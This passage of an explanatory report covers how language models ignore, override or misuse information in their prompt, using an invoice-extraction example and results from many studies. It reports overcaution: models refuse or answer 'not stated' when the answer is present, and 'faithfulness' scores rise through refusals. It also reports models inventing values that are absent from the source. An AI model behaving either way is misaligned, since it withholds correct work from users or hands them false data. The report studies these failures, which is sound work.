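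The form of the question mattered even more. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question about a capital with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of learned answers by up to 95 percentage points. A rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate with another, and the firm should test the exact wording it intends to use.

On this evidence, models from 2026 should rarely return 30 when the invoice's payment terms are clearly printed as 45, because the prompt contains one document, the task is to report what it states, and an instruction can rule out other sources. However, the experiments used a single sentence about one fact, which is much simpler than a full invoice.

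### When the answer takes more than one step

Learned knowledge has more opportunities to interfere when a model must assemble its answer from many parts of the source. Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* by having models turn descriptions of business processes into formal diagrams of the steps. Most companies handle sales orders in much the same way, so a model has probably seen many accounts of the standard sequence in training.

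The researchers took four standard processes and made two unusual versions of each. One ran the steps in reverse, so that a sales order began with the confirmation and ended with the customer's inquiry. The other kept the structure of the diagram but shuffled the names of the steps. Ten models drew diagrams from written descriptions and, separately, from event logs, which record the order of steps in individual cases. The researchers then scored how similar each diagram was, from 0 to 1, to the standard, reversed and shuffled versions. They counted a clear hallucination when a diagram drawn from a reversed or shuffled source was closest to the standard version.

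With the ordinary prompt, there were 27 such cases from written descriptions and 20 from event logs, or about 34% and 25% of the 80 attempts for each type of source (ten models, four processes and two unusual versions of each process). A stricter prompt that told the models to disregard their background knowledge and rely fully on the input roughly halved the counts, to 13 and 10, but compliance was still far from the 100% in the one-sentence tests.

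Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on standard descriptions, with an average similarity of 0.80 to the correct diagram. Its score fell to 0.33 on reversed descriptions and 0.11 on shuffled ones. Given an event log in which every sales order ran backwards, it produced a diagram that matched the standard process perfectly, and did so again under the strict prompt. The prompts also listed the valid step names, so a model familiar with sales orders could have put them in the usual order without using the log.

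The models date from 2024 and 2025. Not every low score reflects learned knowledge, because a backwards process is awkward to describe and a model may have lost track of it. The clear hallucinations are better evidence that learned knowledge overrode the prompt than the falling averages are, because the hallucinated output resembled the specific process that training would suggest.

Earlier results show the same problem in logic puzzles. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed the text of 97 well-known puzzles slightly so that the answers became obvious. One puzzle asks whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all end up the same colour, if two of different colours both change to the third colour whenever they meet. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons,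 so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

Every model did worse on the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% correct to 74.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 79.4% to 17.5%. In 38 of the 97 solutions from OpenAI's o1, annotators found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle.

A control experiment shows that the familiar wording itself was causing errors, and rules out the explanation that the models couldn't solve the easy versions. For 64 of these versions, the researchers kept the logic but changed the setting, for instance by turning the chameleons into football fans. All the models tested did better on these than on the altered originals. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. Newer models did better overall, so these numbers are a poor guide to current error rates.

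In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested how more recent models respond when familiar names are replaced. They wrote 12 questions on each of 100 Wikipedia introductions, some answerable by copying and others by calculation or inference. They then made ten altered versions of each text, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the invented details consistent, so that the dead and injured, for example, still added up to the total casualties. Each question still required the same reasoning.

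All nine models reasoned less accurately about the invented versions. On questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the test, dropped from 95.67% to 92.30% across all questions. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the gap grew from 3.10 points at low reasoning effort to 4.36 at high.

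But the models rarely failed by giving the real-world answer. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented texts matched the answer to the original question. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that a model ignores the text and recites what it remembers. The drop may partly come from losing the help of learned knowledge, which usually agrees with a text about real people and supports the right answer. An invented text removes this support without necessarily introducing a competing answer.

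Texts that mix real and invented details come closer to a conflict. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details, accuracy fell as the replaced share approached half and partly recovered beyond that. Recall may have been so much rarer here than in the process diagrams because the fully invented texts removed most of the cues for it, while the unusual sales orders kept all the familiar step names. The invoice is closer to the sales orders, since "payment terms" is a familiar label with an unfamiliar value.

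All of these studies created their conflicts deliberately. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that conflicts are rare in text retrieved by a search system, and that artificial data exaggerates how often models reject the context. The lecture also reports that, counter-intuitively, contradictory text had less effect on a model's answers about facts that change regularly than on its answers about facts that never change. If this extends to tax, a model would tend to keep using the VAT rate it learned in training even when the prompt gives a newer one.

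Even rare conflicts can be a problem for the firm, because they won't be spread evenly over its invoices. A supplier with 45-day terms prints those terms on every invoice, so the model can make errors on the same account month after month.

### Giving the source more weight during generation

Since the error arises when the source has too little influence on the next token, one remedy is to increase that influence by changing the scores before the software draws a token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced a method called context-aware decoding. It computes the scores twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without, and amplifies the difference. For each token $w$, the adjusted score is

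$$\tilde z(w)=(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}}(w)-\alpha\,z_{\text{without}}(w)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment and $\alpha=0$ leaves the scores unchanged. The effect on the odds is to replace $s$ with $s^{1+\alpha}$. In the example with $s=6$, the model returned 45 only 40% of the time. With $\alpha=1$ the factor becomes 36, the odds rise from 2 to 3 to 4 to 1, and the model returns 45 in 80% of runs.

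Shi and colleagues report that their method raised factuality scores by 14.3% for summaries written by LLaMA, Meta's open model, without further training. They found it particularly effective when the source contradicted the model's learned knowledge.

The method amplifies the source's effect on the model's predictions, even when that effect is wrong. Suppose the model confuses the two amounts on the invoice and gives the previous balance a 60% chance of being the total due. Without the invoice, both amounts would be equally likely. Learned knowledge did not cause this error, so suppressing it does not correct the prediction, and the adjustment with $\alpha=1$ raises the probability of the wrong amount to 69%.

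Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, use a simpler adjustment, which adds a bonus to the score of every token that occurs in the source:

$$\tilde z_t(w)=\begin{cases}z_t(w)+\Delta_t(w) & \text{if } w \text{ occurs in the source}\\ z_t(w) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the basic version, the bonus is a constant. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which would raise the probability of 45 in the example from 40% to 83%. But if "30" also appears on the invoice, as in the date 30 June, both numbers receive the same bonus and the odds between them don't change.

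Two further versions adapt the bonus. One makes it larger when the source has a greater effect on the model's predictions:

$$\Delta_t=\delta_{\min}+(\delta_{\max}-\delta_{\min})\cdot D$$

$D$ measures the difference between the probabilities with and without the source, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other version also gives a larger bonus to tokens that receive more of the network's attention or are closer in meaning to the source. This could help separate the payment terms from the date.

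Zhang and colleagues, who are a different group from the survey authors of the same name, tested the method on three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. It did well when the source and learned knowledge agreed, and poorly when they conflicted. These are the accuracies for Llama 3 8B on two sets of questions:

| Method | Source agrees with learned knowledge | Source contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
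| Context-aware decoding | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 48.4% | 86.5% |
| Boosting, adapted to the source's effect | 73.1% | 34.9% |
| Boosting, adapted to each token | 73.4% | 32.4% |

AdaCAD is a variant of context-aware decoding that adjusts its strength according to how much the source changes the model's predictions. It also had the highest accuracy on conflicting sources for the other two models. Boosting therefore looks like the wrong choice for the 45-day terms, where the purpose is to overcome a conflict.

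Its advantages were in summarization. On short summaries of BBC articles, the version that adapts to the source's effect scored 66.85 for factual consistency with Llama 3 8B, against 45.77 for context-aware decoding. On a sample of news summaries and answers to conflict questions, human raters gave the version that adapts to each token 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, against 4.03 for AdaCAD and 3.82 for context-aware decoding. The main comparisons leave out ordinary decoding, so they rank the methods but don't show how much any of them improves on it.

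Researchers are still publishing new variants, including *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and the factorized method of *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026). Augenstein reports that a comparison of many techniques, from simple prompting to changes inside the network, produced no clear winner.

Many firms cannot use any of these methods, because they all require access to the model's scores for the whole vocabulary and a way to change them before it samples each token. A firm has both when it runs an open model on its own computers, but not when it rents a model that returns text without token probabilities, as the GPT-6 models do when reasoning is on.

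A stricter alternative is a model that can only answer by marking a stretch of the source, so it cannot return 30 unless that number appears there. Longpre and colleagues tested such a model and found that learned answers almost disappeared. However, after the name swap, it gave some other wrong answer to at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before.

### When to copy, correct or flag a faulty source

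These remedies are meant to make the model follow the source, but sources contain mistakes. Longpre and colleagues made some passages deliberately absurd, for example by replacing Saint Peter at the gates of heaven with the United Nations, and they note that a model may have good reason to doubt such a text. Xie and colleagues warn that models that readily accept fluent passages are easy to deceive, for instance by a malicious tool that returns false information.

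A policy of favoring learned knowledge over the prompt fails when that knowledge is out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina's men's football team, who were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match needs to accept the new result from its prompt. Augenstein considers the question of when a source should override learned knowledge underexplored. In an automated workflow, the answer depends largely on what the output is for and whether learned knowledge is relevant to it.

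A workflow should copy values from a document when its output is meant to record what the document states. The 45-day terms are an agreement between two companies, and although a model may have learned what suppliers usually ask for, that is no evidence of what this supplier agreed to. The same applies to the invoice amounts and the supplier's bank details. An unusual value is not necessarily a mistake, but the process diagrams suggest that models can "correct" a document merely because it departs from the norm.

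Correction makes more sense when the user wants to know about the world and the document is only one piece of evidence. A chat assistant that finds a wrong date for a famous event on a web page should give the right one and mention the discrepancy. But the correction is only as reliable as the model's learned knowledge. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, the five models answered between 39.6% and 62.0% of the questions correctly without a document. A general instruction to prefer learned knowledge would replace many true statements with false ones, especially on obscure subjects. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check claims from unverified sources against what they know, but has not tested this against deliberate attacks.

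Flagging is better when a discrepancy matters and the model has no authority to settle it, as with the VAT rate. The workflow should keep the printed rate of 18 and report separately that the legal rate is 19. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) also argues in its title against simply picking one source over the other.

Flags take up people's time, so they should depend on something more definite than what a model has learned to treat as normal. Otherwise the supplier with 45-day terms would trigger a false alarm every month. The firm can check the VAT rate against the law and the payment terms against the contract. It also needs records to catch fraud. If a criminal sends a copy of the invoice with a different bank account number, the model's learned knowledge won't expose the change, but a comparison with the supplier's details on file will.

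## When stated information fails to shape the answer

A model can contradict its source even when its training doesn't suggest a different answer. Training may lead it to expect payment terms of 30 days, but not that a supplier is owed €1,480.00 instead of €1,840.00. If the model returns the previous balance as the total due, it has failed to use the total stated in the prompt. It may have missed the line, matched the label to the neighbouring amount, or failed to carry the figure through its written reasoning. Researchers use controlled prompts and measurements inside the network to tell these causes apart.

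### How attention carries information

Inside the network, each token has a state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Most of the computation works on one position at a time. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so the printed amount can influence the answer only through attention. At the position where the model is about to write the total, each attention head scores the positions so far, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the information from those positions in proportion:

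$$\text{update}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the information that $j$ supplies. If a head scores the correct amount 2 points higher than the previous balance, and no other position matters, the weights are 88% and 12%. If the lead is only 0.2, the weights are 55% and 45%, and the update blends the two amounts almost equally. A model has many heads in each layer, so one blended update doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer.

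The model also has to connect each amount with its label, which researchers call binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied binding in nine open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, using short template texts that link items in groups, as in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie." They copied internal states from one prompt into another and observed which item the model returned. The models relied partly on an item's place in the list. In lists of 20 groups, this signal was precise at both ends but imprecise in the middle, where the model often returned an item near the one indicated. The models compensated with two other signals, one based on the word paired with the answer and one pointing directly to the answer. This suggests that a page with two labelled amounts is easier for a model than a statement of account with twenty similar lines.

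### When evidence has too little influence

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, measured how much a piece of evidence contributes to the attention updates by comparing pairs of prompts that differed only in that evidence. For example, one prompt might support the year 2024 and the other 2029. When they compared the probabilities of a token, they also added the same partial answer to both prompts, so that any difference had to come from the evidence. For the invoice, the second prompt would contain a copy with a different total due, such as €1,560.00.

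At layer $\ell$ and position $i$, the contribution of the evidence is the part of the attention update that comes from the evidence's own tokens, $E$:

$$B_{\ell,i}=\sum_{a}\sum_{j\in E}\alpha^{(a)}_{ij}\,v^{(a)}_j$$

The first sum runs over the attention heads $a$. Let $\Delta B$ be the difference in this contribution between the two prompts, and let $g$ measure how sensitive a token's log-probability is to it. The evidence then changes the log-probability by approximately

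$$\delta\approx\sum_{\ell,i}\lVert g_{\ell,i}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta B_{\ell,i}\rVert\cos\theta_{\ell,i}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $\Delta B$. The formula gives two conditions for the evidence to have a substantial effect. The contributions must be large enough, which requires both a sizeable $\Delta B$ and an output that is sensitive to it. They must also not cancel. Contributions of +2.0, +1.5 and −0.3 add up to 3.2, which makes the token about 25 times as probable. If the last one is −3.4, the sum is 0.1 and the probability rises by only about a tenth, even though every contribution is large.

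Chen and colleagues also tested whether the internal state carried the evidence in a form the model could use. They ran the altered prompt, added the difference between the two prompts' states at the final position, and checked whether the next token changed back to the one the model chose with the original evidence. It did in 81% of cases on average, compared with 34% for states without the evidence content and 21% for states from mismatched evidence. The matched state restored the choice in 93% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 80% for Mistral-7B and 71% for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Qwen2.5-7B the state without evidence content also restored it in 44%.

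This test concerned a single token in purpose-built prompts. To study more natural errors, Chen and colleagues used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which annotators have marked the hallucinations. They restarted generation just before a hallucinated fact. The three models chose the supported fact about 62% of the time with the evidence intact, but only 8% to 14% of the time when the researchers removed the evidence's contribution to attention.

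Amplifying the contribution also repaired some decisions that had gone wrong. Among these RAGTruth cases, the share of continuations that stated the supported fact rose from 28.8% to 57.5% when the contribution was four times its original size. With an equally large change in a random direction, the share was 25.0%. Whether amplification worked depended on how far the correct token trailed its strongest competitor. In many of these cases, the evidence had therefore reached the network but influenced it too weakly to decide the answer.

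All three models are open and have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and small models can be particularly bad at using a source. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that models of up to 7 billion parameters failed to extract the answer 85% to 100% of the time from passages that contained it, mostly because they disregarded the passage. The 81% figure therefore doesn't show how often frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 neglect evidence, or that weak contributions cause their errors. Amplification is also difficult to apply as a remedy, because it requires access to the model's internals and knowledge of which text is the relevant evidence.

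### Similar values in the same prompt

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem to the two-amounts one, in which a prompt gives several successive values for one variable and asks for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B was almost always right when the other lines were unrelated, but its accuracy fell as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and none was invented.

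In a related test with updated preferences, even when the model had answered with an old value, a probe could usually still read the current one from the network's final state. The probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 6.4% when the labels were shuffled. Old values received a larger share of attention in Qwen's wrong answers than in its correct ones.

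Guo and colleagues explain the effect of repeated updates with a simplified one-layer model that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. For a current value with score $s_c$ and $k$ old values with scores $s_1,\dots,s_k$, this gives

$$P(\text{current})=\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{s_j}}$$

If a model gives the current value nine times the weight of each old value, it returns the current value 90% of the time when there is one old value, but only 50% of the time when there are nine. Old values can therefore cause errors even when each has much less weight than the current one.

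Stronger models can handle many more old values before they make errors. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. But newer models also made many errors when the histories were more complicated. In logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with nine of its attempts cut off by the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the current state.

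A single invoice is more like that list than like the log. The firm has more reason to worry if it gives the model a year of correspondence, including revised invoices and credit notes, and asks how much the firm now owes.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, found similar confusion across 39 models. The models read lists that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories, then were asked for either the first or the latest value in each. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Of the errors on the latest value, 56.1% were earlier values from the right category and only 0.2% were invented values. In most of the other errors, the model returned no value.

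The averages hide large differences between models. In recalling the latest values, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170.3 out of a maximum of about 188 and OpenAI's o1 scored only 22.0, although o1 was among the best at recalling first values. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that under heavy interference, models increasingly returned values that had never appeared in the prompt, but Chattaraj and Raj hardly saw this. Both studies found that when there were few competing values, wrong answers tended to come from elsewhere in the prompt. Checking that 1840.00 appears on the invoice would therefore not catch the error.

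### Losing a value while writing the answer

A model that reasons before answering adds its own text to the context, which can make the source harder to use. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a long table of numbered keys, each paired with a random string. The prompt either named the key to look up or required the model to solve a maths problem to find it. Because the strings were random, learned knowledge could neither help nor interfere.

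Across prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B returned the right string from a table an average of 80.6% of the time when the prompt gave the key, but 27.1% when the model had to work out the key first. Mistakes in the maths don't explain the difference. In a follow-up, the researchers took cases where the model had solved the problem, stopped it as it began the lookup, and supplied the correct key along with the exact text that preceded the value in the table. The model only had to copy the string, but did so correctly just 40.7% of the time. The researchers suspect that related text produced during reasoning interferes with copying.

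To remedy this, they train the model to mark passages that it copies from the context. Inside such a passage, the software blocks every token that would not continue an exact match with the earlier text. On the version with the maths problem, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 23.0% to 97.6% at shorter lengths.

A model can copy text exactly and still copy the wrong value. If a copied passage on the invoice begins with "1,", it can continue with either "480" or "840". If it begins with the label "Total due" and continues through the amount, only "480" fits. Copying a value together with its label is therefore safer than copying the value alone. However, the searchable text includes what the model has already written, so the model can also copy a mistake from its own reasoning.

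### Length, position and distracting text

A long prompt might cause errors because the model can't find the relevant text, or because it finds the text but uses it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues separated these causes by asking models to recite the evidence word for word as well as solve the problem (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, 2025). With multiple-choice questions extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 questions, but its accuracy in answering fell by 24.2%.

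Replacing the extra text with blank space reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The researchers then blocked attention to the filler, so that the model could use only the evidence and the question, which were now 30,000 positions apart. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still dropped from 97% to 47%. Accuracy also fell when the blank space came first and the evidence stood directly before the question, so the distance between them doesn't fully explain the drop. Two commercial models from the same period, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, added the numbers perfectly at every length with blank filler, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

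Du and colleagues improved accuracy by having the model recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt containing only that evidence. On school maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of added text, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the recitation is right. If the model recites the previous balance as the total due, for example, the error still occurs, only at an earlier step.

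Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes a way to measure how much of the benefit of evidence survives in a full prompt. It compares the score with no evidence, $S_{\text{no}}$, the score with only the relevant passages, $S_{\text{isolated}}$, and the score with the full context, $S_{\text{full}}$:

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{isolated}}-S_{\text{no}}}$$

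If a model gets 10% of fields right without the document, 95% from the relevant lines alone and 78% from the whole document, it recovers 80% of the benefit of seeing those lines alone. A low share suggests a problem with the surrounding text, but if the model scores low on the isolated lines, shortening the document won't be enough. In controlled tests with five open models, Xia found that the models recovered less of this benefit when the same evidence was in a long input.

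Accuracy depends on the kind of surrounding text as well as the amount. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) kept the prompt at 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens, and varied only how closely the irrelevant records resembled the relevant one. Unrelated records did little harm. Records in the same format reduced accuracy to 88.9% for a Claude model, 96.7% for GPT-4.1 and about 85% for Gemma, an open model from Google. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Claude and GPT-4.1 recovered when the records had very similar names, so greater resemblance does not always reduce accuracy further. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that the harm from passages related to the question was not proportional to their share of the prompt.

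A one-page invoice is far too short to cause most of these effects. The firm would create the problem if it put a hundred invoices into one prompt to make fewer calls, since every page would add more amounts in the same format.

### "Don't make it up"

*Not All Needles Are Found*, by Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), tests length, position, and prompt wording together. The researchers inserted invented facts about fictional characters into text from Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* so models could not answer from memory. Each quiz's 30 questions tested whether a model could find stated facts, draw inferences from them, and recognize when the text did not contain an answer. The researchers called the last measure "faithfulness".

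They tested four fast, inexpensive models of the kind that companies use for high-volume automation. In the main experiment, they put all the facts in a single paragraph and placed it at ten depths in texts of ten lengths, up to each model's limit. They ran every quiz once with a standard prompt and once with a stricter one, in which they told the model to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was absent, and added, "Don't make it up." GPT-5 mini graded all the answers, including its own, and agreed with a human grader on 59 of the 60 answers the human checked.

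The length of the text and the position of the facts in it hardly affected how well Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found them. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell sharply beyond about 100,000 tokens, and dropped to around 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 78.7% of the facts overall and 68.0% at its maximum length. Its accuracy on inferences was lowest in the middle of the text, where it fell to nearly 50%.

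A second experiment scattered ten facts through texts of maximum length in nine different patterns. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 mini found all ten when they were evenly spread or mostly near the two ends, but none in one pattern that clustered them around the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "distributional collapse" and attribute it to the scattering of facts. That explanation is hard to reconcile with GPT-5 mini's perfect score on evenly spread facts, and trouble with the middle of the text seems likelier. Claude's results fit the researchers' explanation better, since it found only three of the ten evenly spread facts. But each model took only one quiz per pattern and prompt and answered all the questions in a single response, so one bad response could lower the score for a whole pattern. The researchers' significance test treats the ten answers as independent, which overstates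 the certainty.

The stricter prompt had very different effects on the four models in the main experiment:

| Model | Stated facts found, standard prompt | Stated facts found, strict prompt | "Faithfulness", standard prompt | "Faithfulness", strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
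| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |

The prompt raised GPT-5 mini's faithfulness score by almost 16 points, but the model found fewer of the stated facts. The trade-off was worse at its maximum text length, where faithfulness rose from 73% to 90% and the share of facts found fell from 89% to 72%. The researchers attribute much of the apparent improvement to refusals, because faithfulness looked best in the longest texts and at the deepest placements, where the model also failed to find stated facts. A model that answered "Not mentioned" to every question would score 100% for faithfulness and find none of the facts. The same prompt raised DeepSeek's faithfulness by 4.5 points and lowered its share of facts found by only 0.7 points.

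The score treats a refusal as safe, but returning "not stated" for a total due that is on the page is also a contextual hallucination, although it is less likely to make the payment program send money. The firm's prompt tells the model to return "not stated" for missing values, and this instruction could also lead the model to return it for values that are present. To find out, the firm has to test the instruction on both present and absent fields and count the errors on each separately.

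## When the prompt lacks the answer and the model supplies one

The invoice has no purchase-order number, so the only right output for that field is "not stated". A model that returns "4471" is over-answering, which means giving an answer when the source does not contain one. The opposite error is over-abstention, which means declining to answer when the source does contain the answer, as when a model returns "not stated" for payment terms that the invoice lists as 45 days. The invented number is harder to notice than the wrong "not stated" because it looks like one copied from the invoice.

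### What a required field does

A format that requires a real value in every field leaves no way to report that one is missing. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested whether such a format causes over-answering by itself. Thirteen models received a social media post that showed the number of likes and replies but none of the replies' text, and had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in prose, in structured fields that could also hold a value for missing evidence, or in required fields with no such value. The table gives the share of outputs that described a reaction the model could not have seen, mostly from 40 trials per cell:

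| Model | Prose | Fields that allow "insufficient evidence" | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 rarely invented a reaction unless the format required one. Haiku scored 0% on required fields only because it refused in prose all 40 times, and a payment program can't parse a prose refusal. Allowing "insufficient evidence" as an answer helped the open models little, and eight of them still invented a reaction at least 92% of the time. Telling the models not to infer a reaction made no difference for four of six, including GPT-5.5, when fields were required.

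The type of field mattered too. In a second test, the models filled in forms about support calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 picked a customer mood from a fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation. In that free-text field, it wrote "no quote available." An order number is more like a quotation than a mood, because the model has to copy it from the source. GPT-5.5's 100% therefore probably overstates the risk for an order-number field that accepts any text, but a digits-only field wouldn't allow a reply like "no quote available."

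Some prompts require the model to make up a value. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs a model that can't find a required value to enter the first one on the list of permitted values, unless the format specifies a default.

### The same question with and without the answer

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built PFaithBench to measure over-answering and over-abstention on the same questions. (They are a different group from the two earlier ones led by a Zhang.) One item asks when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. One version of the passage mentions the beginnings of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852". The other version omits only those four words.

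The benchmark has 3,344 such pairs. In 1,000 of them, the answer depends on several passages, and the researchers replaced one of these with an irrelevant passage. For the rest, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the answer, and two postgraduate students checked the result. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied text, not to guess, and to reply "I don't know" if the text was insufficient.

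A judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output, labelled each response correct ($C$), wrong ($W$) or an abstention ($\text{IDK}$). If $y^+$ is the response to the sufficient text and $y^-$ the response to the insufficient one, the main measures are

$$\text{over-answering}=P(y^-\in\{C,W\}),\qquad \text{over-abstention}=P(y^+=\text{IDK})$$

$$\text{leakage}=P(y^-=C)$$

Leakage is the share of insufficient texts for which the model still gives the reference answer, presumably from learned knowledge. A fourth measure is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right:

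$$\text{both right}=P(y^+=C,\;y^-=\text{IDK})$$

This last measure requires paired texts. Suppose a model correctly answers every question about dates and declines every question about names, whatever the text contains. If half the questions are about dates and half about names, it scores 50% on both the sufficient and the insufficient texts. Judging by these scores, it often recognizes when an answer is missing, but it gets no pair right. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, answered 69.0% of questions correctly from sufficient texts and abstained on 68.9% of insufficient ones, but it got both right for only 47.0% of questions. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does the same with language puzzles, pairing each solvable puzzle with a copy that lacks one example.

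### Results for open models

Zhang and colleagues report results for 27 open models, twelve of them tested both with and without their reasoning mode, for a total of 39 entries. The models have 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and date from April 2026 or earlier. Over-answering was more common than over-abstention in 34 of the 39 entries. Llama 3.3 70B had an over-answering rate of 32.6% and an over-abstention rate of 7.7%. Olmo 3 7B had the lowest over-answering rate, at 12.2%, but it also declined 48.4% of the questions it could have answered from the text.

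Zhang and colleagues link over-answering to learned knowledge because every model showed some leakage. However, in their averages for each model family, leakage makes up only 15% to 41% of over-answers, so most over-answers did not match the reference. The measure misses some uses of learned knowledge, such as facts that a model recalls incorrectly. Even if a model invented an order number for every invoice, leakage would be close to zero, because the model could hardly have learned the real numbers in training.

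The effect of reasoning mode varied between models:

| Model | Reasoning mode | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | off | 33.8% | 8.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 56.4% | 4.0% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | off | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | on | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | off | 32.1% | 5.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | on | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |

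Reasoning mode raised over-answering in ten of the twelve models. Over-abstention moved in the opposite direction from over-answering in all twelve, which suggests that the mode mainly changes how willing a model is to answer. Qwen3.5-9B is an exception, because with reasoning on it also got more pairs right than any other entry in the benchmark. Neither its family nor its size explains this, since over-answering rose sharply in the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models of the same family. A firm that can switch reasoning on or off should test both settings on its own documents.

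Commercial models over-answer too. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's records do not state. With the full record, over-answering ranged from 9.3% for Claude Haiku to 30.2% for GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt contained only the latest visit, the rates fell to 0.6% and 10.5%. The full record may have offered more material for a plausible wrong answer.

### Training for one error can increase the other

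Zhang and colleagues also trained models to reduce both errors, using reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for the outputs it produces. With insufficient text, an abstention earned +1 and any answer −1. With sufficient text, a correct answer earned +1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. The researchers then varied how much of the training data contained the answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions with a single passage:

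| Training examples that contain the answer | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 80.1% | 0% |
| 25% | 9.6% | 15.0% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 10.5% | 73.4% |
| 75% | 34.5% | 3.0% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |

A balanced mixture worked best, but only if both kinds of example came from the same sources. In another experiment, all the sufficient examples were multi-passage questions and all the insufficient ones were single-passage questions. After this training, Llama over-answered 63.4% of the multi-passage questions and wrongly declined 61.7% of the single-passage ones. It had apparently learned to recognize the type of question instead of checking whether the text contained the answer. The same could happen to the firm if it trained a model on invoices where only one supplier's layout lacked the order number.

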